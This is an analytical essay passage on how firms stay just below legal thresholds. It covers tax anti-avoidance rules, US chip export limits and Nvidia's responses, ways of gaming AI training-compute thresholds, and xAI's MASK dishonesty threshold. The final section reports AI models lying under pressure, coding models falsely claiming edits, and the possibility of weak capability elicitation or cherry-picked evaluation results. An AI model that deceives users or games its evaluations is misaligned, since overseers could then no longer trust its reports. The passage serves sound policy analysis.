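If the chance of losing is 16 per cent, as it was for the relabelled hostels, the penalty would have to exceed 460 per cent of the tax to make this scheme unprofitable on average. A penalty of 40 per cent mainly discourages schemes that the authority is likely to find.

The lower rate for disclosure is meant to help the tax authority find schemes. The taxpayer has to explain the relevant facts in the return or a statement attached to it. In *Patel* the Tax Court refused to accept later disclosure, which would let people wait to see whether anyone noticed. But disclosure also makes a challenge more likely. A taxpayer who keeps quiet and has a 30 per cent chance of losing 140 expects to pay 42. If she discloses, she would lose only 120, but she expects to pay more than 42 if her chance of losing rises above 35 per cent.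 For a taxpayer who considers only the expected payment, the discount is too small unless the tax authority was likely to find the scheme anyway.

### Why agencies hold back

The chance of a challenge depends on the agency, and agencies are often reluctant to use their broadest powers. McBarnet reports that after *Ramsay* and *Furniss*, the Inland Revenue told its inspectors not to rely on the new doctrine without clearance from the centre. It didn't want a taxpayer with a sympathetic case to test the doctrine's limits in court. An accounting regulator expressed a similar concern to her, that "a daft judge can kill a standard."

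Winning carried risks too, as it did for the accounting panel, and even informal advice could become a precedent. British accountants often asked the Revenue about hypothetical transactions or unnamed clients. Officials disliked giving rulings this way, but they learned from the questions what advisers were planning next.

Complaints about legal certainty also put pressure on an agency. After the new British cases, solicitors' and accountants' bodies objected that the approach was unclear, retrospective and open to arbitrary use, and the Revenue met them to negotiate how far it would go. In Australia, a government review of business tax wanted a board to advise on the country's general anti-avoidance rule and a statement of when it would apply. The aim was to provide clarity without "mapping the minefield". McBarnet replies that this only restates the problem, since any such guidance would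 also show advisers which schemes were safe.

An agency can still hope, as the British accounting regulators did, that a power will deter people even when it isn't used. McBarnet warns that this effect wears off once people take the agency's silence as a sign that it is unsure what the power covers.

The American experience after 2010 is similar. Congress had strengthened the doctrine, and the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), responded by restricting its use. A 2011 directive reposted by OIC Attorney (2011) confined the new penalty to the economic substance doctrine, although the statute also covers "any similar rule of law". Examiners also needed an executive's approval to raise the doctrine. The IRS dropped that requirement in 2022, and Crowe's *Codified Economic Substance* reports that challenges appear to have risen since. The statute's wording hadn't changed, so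 the internal approval requirement may have affected taxpayers' risk as much as the text did.

It's less clear why the IRS was cautious. McBarnet would point to the risk of bad precedents, but officials may have thought it unfair to let individual examiners impose a penalty with no good-faith defence. They also had little official interpretation to guide them. According to *Longstanding Questions on Economic Substance Penalties Resurface Amidst Rising Tide of Cases* (Hani and Tebbs, 2024), the government had still issued no regulations interpreting the clause by 2024.

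### A clause for a single threshold

A lawmaker can avoid some of these difficulties by writing an anti-avoidance clause that covers only one threshold. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone with $27,000 in cash could avoid the report by making three deposits of $9,000, so Congress made it a separate crime, called structuring, to split deposits to avoid the report.

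A prosecutor has to prove that the depositor split the cash to avoid the report, and a long run of deposits just under 10,000 dollars is useful evidence. She doesn't have to show what the reporting law was for, or that the deposits defeated that purpose. This makes the clause much easier to apply than a GAAR.

It also makes the clause over-inclusive, because the cash may be lawful. A shopkeeper may dislike paperwork, or may deposit her takings whenever they approach $10,000 because her insurance covers no more than that. In the second case she hasn't committed the crime, but her bank records look the same as a criminal's. The IRS could seize money on suspicion of structuring, and owners had to fight to get it back. *JCT Describes Taxpayer First Act* (Tax Notes, 2018) describes a bill that included new requirements for such seizures. The version that Congress passed in 2019 limited seizures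 to money from an illegal source or money structured to hide another crime.

The American merger rules have a milder clause. If the parties use a transaction or other device to avoid notifying the antitrust authorities, the authorities disregard it and judge whether notification is required by the substance of the deal. The clause was in force throughout the period in which Kepler and colleagues found dozens of extra deals just below the notification threshold.

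That doesn't prove the clause useless. It can't easily reach a buyer who really pays a lower price, because there is no device to disregard. It should work better against an artificially low estimate of a later payment, but only if someone examines the estimate, and the authorities receive no file on a deal that needs no notification. The clause may also have deterred cruder methods, such as buying a business in two halves. Wollmann found that kidney dialysis companies didn't cluster below the threshold and attributed this to legal risk, which suggests that some buyers take that risk seriously.

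The effect of a full GAAR is harder to measure. A legislature usually applies it to every taxpayer at once, so there is no similar group for comparison, and there is no record of the schemes that advisers drop. Cases such as *Liberty Global* show that a catch-all can defeat a scheme once someone challenges it, but not how many other companies considered the same plan and decided against it.

### Punishing what the text allowed

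Critics object that these clauses penalise people for following the law as written. A company can meet every condition for a deduction in the tax code, then learn years later that a court thinks Congress didn't intend the result. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports that business and taxpayer groups made a version of this argument when they asked the Tenth Circuit to rehear the case. They said that without a real test of when such a clause is relevant, the IRS has a "blank check" to challenge routine transactions.

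The objection is especially strong in *Liberty Global*, because Congress chose the dates that created the gap, and a judge can't always tell a mistake from a concession. The Treasury had also tried to close the gap by regulation but had failed to follow the procedure for public comment.

One reply is that the anti-avoidance clause is also part of the text, so a taxpayer who meets the conditions for a deduction but fails that clause hasn't met all the law's conditions. British courts used to quote Lord Clyde's remark that every man is entitled to order his affairs so as to pay less tax. Ross Martin's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) at a glance* explains that HMRC's guidance rejects that as a guide to the law since the GAAR and says Parliament has set a limit. Liberty Global had also planned a series of steps that it later admitted had no substantial purpose apart from tax, so it was not an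 innocent party caught out by an obscure phrase.

This answers the complaint about notice only if people can predict roughly what the clause covers. The British test is more predictable, because an arrangement is safe if reasonable people disagree about it. Under the Tenth Circuit's test, a taxpayer has to predict what a court will think Congress intended, and two lawyers could easily differ on that.

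The reply is also much stronger for the tax than for the penalty. Cancelling a benefit puts the taxpayer back where she would have been without the scheme, while a penalty leaves her worse off for having misjudged an open question. Montana's court struck down the "reasonable and proper" speed law because drivers faced punishment without knowing the limit. Strict liability for a tax penalty raises a similar worry about fairness, even though the penalty isn't a criminal sentence. Tax Controversy 360 recommends disclosing even long-accepted planning if there is a risk of challenge, and says it can be hard to predict what the IRS will attack. A taxpayer who discloses a scheme and loses pays no GAAR penalty in Canada, but in the United States she still owes a 20 per cent penalty, however reasonable her reading of the law was.

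## What did chip makers do when export controls set a number?

The closest parallel in AI to the contest between tax drafters and advisers is over chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most powerful AI chips to China, and it has defined those chips mostly by numerical limits. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, has repeatedly responded to a new limit with a new chip that falls outside it. Anyone can see this from the specifications that chip makers publish.

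### Four ways to measure a chip

The limits have used four measures. One is processing performance, which is the number of calculations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, gives two examples of chips that score 4,800. One does 600 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the other does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

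Link speed is how much data a chip can exchange with other chips each second, in gigabytes (GB). It matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep sharing their results. Performance density is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can pass between a chip and its working memory each second. It matters most for running a finished model. Suppose a model takes up 100 GB and the chip has to read all of it to produce each word. With a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second, the chip can produce at most 48 words a second for one user, however fast it calculates. (Processing performance matters more when the chip serves many users at once, because it can then use each reading of the model for all of them.)

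### October 2022: a limit with two conditions

The first rule covered a chip only if its processing performance was at least 4,800 and its link speed was at least 600 GB a second. A maker could therefore avoid the rule by lowering either one without changing the other. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips with link speeds reduced to below 600 GB a second.

Cutting a chip's link speed slowed training less than cutting its processing performance would have, as some invented figures show. Suppose a chip scores 15,000 for processing performance, and each step of a training run takes 8 seconds of calculation and 2 seconds of exchanging results. Cutting the link speed by a third lengthens the exchange to 3 seconds and the whole step from 10 seconds to 11. Cutting the processing performance to 4,800 instead lengthens the calculation to 25 seconds and the step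 to 27, so the buyer would much prefer the slower link.

A computer needed a licence under the new limit only if it contained a chip that exceeded that limit, so a Chinese company could fill a data centre with A800s.

The bureau took a chip's values from the highest figures in the maker's manual or brochure. A company selling chips usually wants to advertise high figures, so it had a reason not to understate them. The rule also covered chips that someone could program to reach 600 GB a second, so a maker couldn't avoid it by slowing the links with software that the buyer could later remove.

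### October 2023: density replaces link speed

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it had learned that some chips outside the limit offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It named no products in that passage, but the A800 and H800 fit the description. The bureau dropped the link-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a licence.

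It also added a test for performance density, which the Bureau of Industry and Security said in a summary was meant to "preempt future workarounds". The bureau worried that buyers would combine many small chips to match one restricted chip. Under the new test, a data-centre chip with a score of only 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92.

Suppose a chip has an area of 800 square millimetres and a score of 4,800, which gives it a density of 6. A maker who divides the design into three gets chips that score 1,600 each at the same density, and the rule still covers them. Dividing it into four gives chips that score 1,200, which are outside the rule, but the buyer has to connect four times as many chips.

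A second tier below these limits covered data-centre chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A company could sell these to China if it notified the bureau first and the bureau didn't object within 25 days.

A large chip with modest processing performance was outside both tiers. For example, a chip of 800 square millimetres with a score of 2,300 has a density of about 2.9. The new tests did not limit link speed or memory bandwidth. The best response was therefore to cut processing performance and keep the fast connections, the opposite of the A800's design. Nvidia did this with the H20, which it had developed to comply with the rules, according to Fortune (2025).

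Chips for gamers had a separate exemption. If a maker neither designed nor marketed a chip for data centres, the rule covered it only at a score of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card scored above that limit, so the company made a slightly weaker version for China, the RTX 4090D, to stay below it. The exemption also depended partly on how the maker described its product, a less precise test than the score.

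While closing one workaround, the bureau also dropped some open-ended wording. The 2022 rule had also covered items in any other export category that met or exceeded the same performance limits. Exporters complained that this catch-all was burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply, and the bureau replaced it with a list of nine categories. The old wording wouldn't have covered the A800, because it applied only to products that met or exceeded the limits.

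### April 2025: a licence requirement for one company

The bureau can also notify a company individually that a product needs a licence, even if it is outside the published limits, in what exporters call an "is informed" letter. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to a filing by Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restrictions also covered the MI308, made by Nvidia's rival AMD.

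This power is much easier to use than a general anti-avoidance rule. The government only had to point to a risk. It didn't have to show that Nvidia had designed the H20 to defeat the law's purpose, or persuade a court. But the notice applied only to future exports, so Nvidia kept the money from the H20s it had already sold and paid no penalty for them, and the chips stayed in China.

The notice was still expensive for Nvidia (2025), which recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, almost as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold in the same quarter. A maker that expects such notices has a reason to leave a safety margin below the limit, as the owners did when they weren't sure which hostels counted as large. But the threat has to last to have this effect, and the administration reversed its policy three months later and assured Nvidia that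 it could resume H20 sales (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

The bureau can also rewrite its general rules quickly, because export control law exempts it from the usual public consultation. The Treasury lost its regulations in *Liberty Global* because it had skipped that step. The bureau took a year to respond to the A800, while companies used the orphan subsidiary for several years before Parliament changed the definition.

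### 2026: a limit drawn around existing chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then set the formal terms. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but it would now judge each application on its merits if the chip's processing performance was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 GB a second. A chip has to be under both limits, so a maker can't make up for exceeding one by staying further below the other.

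Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post on a vendor's blog, gives the H200 a score of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second. It gives AMD's MI325X a score of 20,800, 1 per cent below the limit. The bureau seems to have fitted the limit to the chips, since it named both in the rule as examples of what it meant to allow. That makes the MI325X's narrow margin less suspicious than it would be in the bunching studies.

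| Date | Limit | Product | Value on the limited measure | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and link speed of 600 GB/s | A800, H800 | Link speed below 600 GB/s | Link speed dropped, density added |
| October 2023 | Score of 4,800, or a lower score combined with density | H20 | Score below 2,400 | Licence required by individual notice |
| October 2023 | Score of 4,800 for chips not meant for data centres | RTX 4090D | Score below 4,800 | The H20 notice didn't name it |
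| April 2025 | The H20's own memory bandwidth and link speed | H20 | Equal to the limit | Sales allowed again in July 2025 |
| January 2026 | Review of each application if the score is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200 | 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s | Limits on remote access in November 2026 |

The 2026 terms also make it hard to design a chip for the limit. They cover chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch. Exports of a chip to China, measured by total processing performance, can't exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero.

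The bureau no longer relies on advertised specifications either. An independent American laboratory has to confirm the specifications of every shipment. The laboratory chooses which chips to test, so a company can't submit specially prepared ones, as a carmaker might with a test car.

The weakness of reviewing each application is that the outcome depends on the officials. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Kessler has defended the policy by saying that controls should change with technology, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

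China's own restrictions make it hard to judge what the American terms achieved. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, but Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

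Chinese companies can also avoid the limits by renting restricted chips in another country. The bureau noted in October 2023 that Chinese firms were using data centres abroad, and it asked for comments on how to regulate this. For the next three years, it still put more effort into regulating what chips could do than who could use them remotely. The H200 terms require exporters to list certain remote users. Broader limits on selling chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies came only on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

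### Weaker products or the same capability?

One view is that Nvidia complied with the rules. The bureau said it wanted a calibrated approach that wouldn't unduly interfere with trade, and it chose limits that allowed weaker chips to stay on sale. A company that makes a weaker chip to stay under a limit is like the hostel owner who closes some rooms. Nvidia also didn't hide anything, since the specifications were public.

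I think the opposing view, that the chips kept the capability the rules were meant to deny, is right for the A800 and H800. The bureau had a reason to overstate the problem, because it was justifying a stricter rule, but it was also admitting that its first limit had failed after a year. The slower link was a real change to the chip, but it removed little of the capability the bureau cared about.

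The H20 is a harder case. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20. If that refers to processing performance, the H20 was much worse for training large models. The disadvantage could be much smaller when running them, because a chip with a sixth of the processing performance and the same memory bandwidth can serve a single user almost as quickly.

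Whether the H20 defeated the rule's purpose therefore depends on what that purpose was. The bureau said in 2023 that it was worried about China developing and deploying AI models, but it wrote the limits to catch chips for training. Nvidia kept to those limits, and the government then objected to the two features the limits had left out. That looks more like a mistake in choosing what to measure than creative compliance, although Nvidia profited from it.

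### From chips to models

Numerical limits suit chips unusually well because the designer chooses a chip's specifications before production, every chip of that model is nearly identical, and a laboratory can check a sample. This makes the limit easy to enforce, but it also lets a maker confidently design a chip that falls just below it. Training compute is similar, because the developer plans it in advance.

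Developers don't set a model's capabilities at the design stage the way Nvidia set the link speed of the A800. They find out what a model can do by testing it after training, and users may later find out more. A developer would struggle to build a model that falls just short of giving a novice serious help with a weapon, so designing to just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the A800, is less of a danger with a capability threshold. The danger is that a developer who wants a lower test result can put less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. A chip maker has no similar way to get a faster chip past an independent laboratory.

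## Can a training-compute threshold be gamed?

A developer plans its training compute in advance, so it can keep a run under a threshold, much as Nvidia did with its chips. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

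Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's research service, adds practical advantages. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, may be able to check the figure without seeing the model. Training compute also rises with cost, so the duties fall on the developers with the most money. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present. They say this in defence of a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all.

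### Counting the operations

In one method of counting training compute, the total is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of training examples. Doubling the number of parameters and halving the number of examples therefore leaves the count about the same.

The other way starts from the hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on models made by further training existing ones, gives an example. In one stage, 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds. Each chip could do at most 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, and the developer assumed that they ran at 30 per cent of that speed. Multiplying the four numbers gives 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP.

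Developers have some choice over the last of those numbers. When the developer used measured rates instead of a flat 30 per cent for its largest model, the total rose by a factor of about 2.2, to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Both totals are far below 10^25, but a developer whose run came to 1.5 × 10^25 on measured rates could reduce the total to about 6.8 × 10^24 with a similar change of assumption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the existing regimes rely on self-reported figures, so officials face the same problem as with carmakers' tests. They could ask for both kinds of count and compare them. They could also calculate an upper limit by assuming that the chips ran at full speed throughout.

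### Four gaps

Even when a developer counts training compute honestly, the total can fail to reflect the model's capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that improve a model without a matching increase in its training compute.

The simplest way to game the threshold is to train an existing model further, or fine-tune it. The American order didn't specify whether this extra compute counted. The European count is cumulative, and according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* it covers initial training, the generation of artificial training data, and fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos thought most fine-tuning could be ignored, because it typically took less than 1 per cent of the original compute and rarely changed a model's general abilities. They proposed counting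 it only when it exceeded 15 per cent. They calculated that 14.4 per cent more compute cuts a model's prediction errors by about 2 per cent, roughly the smallest improvement that stands out from noise.

Newer training methods have undermined that proposal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that around September 2024 developers found better ways to train models to reason after their initial training. It estimates that these methods give the same performance with about a tenth of the initial compute. In its example, a developer that spends 20 million dollars on initial training and 2 million on later training can match a model that would have needed 200 million and 2 million without these methods. The later training is only 10 per cent of the initial training, so it would not count under the 15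 per cent rule, although it makes up for a tenfold cut in initial training.

The second gap is that developers can reuse existing models. They can train a new "student" model on the outputs of an older "teacher", which is called distillation, or use related techniques to let one model learn from another. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse cuts the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, but the savings vary widely. In one comparison they show, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of two and a half. The tenfold figure rests partly on students that were ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student isn't always as good.

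Third, a developer can expand a small trained model by adding untrained parts and then training the whole. Estimates of the compute this saves range from 20 to 76 per cent. The highest comes from an image model, and the same experiments saved 39 and 60 per cent on two language models. If expansion halves the compute, a model that would have needed 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes 8 × 10^24. This is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 even when both stages of training are counted, because the developer performed fewer operations. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models, in the EU's case to between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24.

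Developers can exploit the last gap by spending more computation when people use the model, for example by letting it produce many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can replace about a hundredfold increase in training computation. In mathematics and coding, much larger amounts can replace a thousandfold increase or more. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU threshold, the revoked American one and the UK's emerging code all leave out the computation spent when the model is used.

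Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that developers would find it worthwhile to save compute in training by using more to run the model. By their figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 operations for each small piece of output. If it used 10^14, it could perform like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which would itself use about 10^12. After about a trillion pieces, the extra compute used in running the model would equal the compute saved in training. If each piece is a word, a service that gives ten million answers of 1,000 words a day would reach that point in 100 days. The trade therefore makes little sense for a popular chatbot, but it could suit someone who needs a few very good answers, such as a way into one particular computer system.

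### A model trained just under the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it further with 15 per cent more, or 1.2 × 10^24. The total is 9.2 × 10^24, so the model is below the 10^25 threshold whether or not the further training counts. A second round of the same size takes the total to 10.4 × 10^24. The model is now above the threshold if all training counts, but still at 8 × 10^24 if only the initial training counts.

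Now suppose the developer stops after one round, but the examples in that round came from a larger teacher model that the developer never released. Training the teacher took 30 × 10^24 FLOP, and using it to generate the examples took another 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the count includes | Total (× 10^24 FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 8.0 | No |
| Initial training and one further round | 9.2 | No |
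| Initial training and two further rounds | 10.4 | Yes |
| One further round, plus running the teacher | 9.5 | No |
| One further round, plus running and training the teacher | 39.5 | Yes |

The EU's count includes generating synthetic data, so running the teacher model to produce the student's training data should count. It is harder to decide whether to add the compute used to train the teacher, and Epoch AI gives this as a reason why "training compute" is difficult to define. Leaving it out lets a developer keep a high-compute model in-house and sell its student without taking on the duties. Adding it in full would catch far too many models, since even a tiny student trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would exceed 30 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

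Pistillo and Villalobos offer two alternatives. The law could cover any student model whose teacher is above the threshold, which has much the same drawback for tiny students. Or it could make the threshold ten times lower for models that reuse other models. The model in the example would then be well above the threshold, but so would a model trained with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP that had gained almost nothing from its teacher.

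The result can also depend on who does the further training. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the responsible provider if it adds more than a third of the original compute. A second company could add 2.4 × 10^24 to the model in the example, which is 30 per cent, and stay within that limit even though the total would exceed 10^25. The one-third limit is therefore another threshold that companies can stay just below. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), written by lawyers for Technology's Legal Edge, reports from experience that fine-tuning with nowhere near a third of the original compute has quickly changed what a model could do.

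### Has anyone done it?

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It estimated that xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took more than 10^26. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch couldn't rule out that they were above it.

No published study seems to have looked for models bunching just below a compute threshold, and the data would make such a study difficult. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch often has to infer it from test scores, and those estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train could easily be listed anywhere between 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, so any cluster just below the threshold would be spread out in the data. Epoch also doesn't count further-trained versions of a model separately, so its list can't show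 whether a developer used the first gap.

Six of the listed models have an estimated training compute between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. If developers had wanted to stay below it, they would probably have trained some of those six with slightly less compute. But the European duties began only in August 2025, after Epoch's list ends, so developers had little reason to stay below the threshold.

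The theory of notches gives some idea of which developers might game the threshold. Training Grok-3 took an estimated 46 times as much computation as the European threshold. Cutting that enough to fit under the threshold would have left the model unable to compete with the best ones, so xAI had more reason to accept the obligations than to avoid them. The temptation is greater for a developer whose planned model is only slightly over the threshold, and more developers will be in that position as computation gets cheaper.

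GPT-5 shows how easily a fall in training compute could be mistaken for avoidance. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, the first such fall between successive GPT models. Epoch's explanation is that new reasoning methods gave better returns than a larger initial run, but OpenAI couldn't yet apply them at the scale of GPT-4.5. Epoch also cites commercial pressure, because Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding and a larger model would have taken too long. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's coding performance as a disaster.

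OpenAI hadn't cut back on computation overall, either. Epoch estimates that its spending on computation for research and development rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to 9 billion in 2025. Much of that went on experiments, which aren't part of the final training run. The American reporting threshold was also no longer in force when GPT-5 came out. A threshold may still have influenced some developer, but a low training-compute figure alone isn't evidence that it did.

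### A first filter

Some of the critics' objections to compute thresholds would apply even if nobody gamed them. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that thresholds don't account for many of the improvements that make models more capable. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, draws on her work and adds that risk depends on more than capability. Cohere has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the four gaps support much of this criticism. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that the European threshold encourages developers to bring models under it without making them less dangerous.

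Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure, but ask what other measure would work better. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that it is currently the most suitable way to pick out models for further scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly treats a threshold as a trigger for reports and evaluations. On this view, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and the tests then show that the model is harmless.

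Erben and colleagues are more specific. They would use a threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and they concede that the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened. A fixed number can't do that job for long. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will have crossed each line, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets here:

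| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators can raise the threshold periodically or tie it to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Developers could still plan around this kind of threshold, since officials would have to announce it before each period, but a model that matched last year's best using much less compute would fall below it without any planning.

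The weak point in the defence of thresholds as a first filter is that they can miss dangerous models. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the threshold catches, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never be evaluated unless officials have some other reason to look at it.

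## Have AI developers gamed the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks?

A threshold based on what a model can do should catch dangerous models that a compute threshold misses. But under a safety framework, the developer usually writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, so it has even more control than the carmakers and banks that produced their own readings. Most capability thresholds also describe a danger in words, without a number that an outsider could check. One of the few clear numbers comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it limits how often a model lies under pressure, which is a behaviour rather than a capability.

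### xAI's line on lying

In August 2025, xAI said in its Risk Management Framework that it would release a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). MASK is a public set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model reports its own beliefs when pressed to lie.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the test in three steps. Suppose a model believes that a certain heater sometimes catches fire. The tester first gives the model a reason to lie, for example by telling it to answer customers for the manufacturer, and asks whether the heater is safe. The tester then asks about the heater separately, without that pressure, to find out what the model believes. Finally, the tester compares the two answers.

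xAI calculates the dishonesty rate by dividing the number of lies by the total number of questions. An answer counts as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts its belief on 430 of those. Its dishonesty rate is 43 per cent, which is below the threshold, although it lied on about 54 per cent of the questions where the test could have detected a lie.

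Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, had a rate of 43 per cent. xAI published that result on the same day as the framework, so when it set the threshold it probably knew that Grok 4 would pass. The result also depended on Grok 4's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation), which told the model to be honest.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9 per cent for a new coding model. xAI said the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The model card didn't mention the threshold. In the same document, xAI said it ran the usual safety tests because people could use the model for general chat.

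The framework had no exemption for coding models. xAI acted like the hostel owner who says her building is really a block of serviced apartments, except that xAI never mentioned the rule it was avoiding. It could have defended itself better by citing the framework's wording, which introduces the thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize".

There is some case for judging a coding model differently, because xAI ran MASK without the software that normally connects this model to a programmer's files, so the test didn't resemble the model's ordinary work. But programmers also need a model to be honest, because they rely on its reports of what it has done. xAI later built a test that, according to its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), checks whether a coding model claims to have made edits or run commands when it hasn't.

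### Just below, and well above

The next model could answer with or without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent with reasoning and 63 per cent without. The framework didn't specify whether to apply the criterion to each mode separately or to an average of the two. Taken separately, the model passed with reasoning and failed without it. If xAI had averaged the two rates according to how often people used each mode, the model would have passed as long as fewer than about 19 per cent of uses were without reasoning.

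xAI also tried adding a short instruction to answer factual questions truthfully. The rates fell to 21 per cent with reasoning and 54 per cent without. But the system prompt that xAI actually deployed had no such instruction, even though the framework said that xAI used system prompts to tell its models not to deceive people. The model card is inconsistent about this, because it first lists the instruction as a safeguard in Grok 4 Fast and then says the deployed prompt doesn't include it.

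A company trying to game the test would probably have acted differently. xAI could easily have cut the better figure by more than half by adding a short instruction to the prompt. Instead, it published the higher figures and advised developers who needed a truthful model to add the instruction themselves.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives rates of 49 per cent with reasoning and 46 per cent without, and says that training the model to be honest reduced its lying. The first figure is so close to the line that chance matters. If the model's true rate on questions of this kind is 49 per cent, a fresh set of 1,000 questions would give a reading of 50 per cent or more about a quarter of the time. A developer that ran the test on several versions of a model, or with several prompts, could therefore get a pass fairly easily by choosing which result to report. Nothing in the card suggests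 that xAI did this.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 27 per cent on "a modified version" of MASK, without explaining the modification. It printed this next to Grok 4's old figure of 43 per cent as evidence that the new model was significantly more honest. It gave no result for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because the test's instructions interfere with those given to each copy. The framework had no rule for what should happen if xAI couldn't test part of a system.

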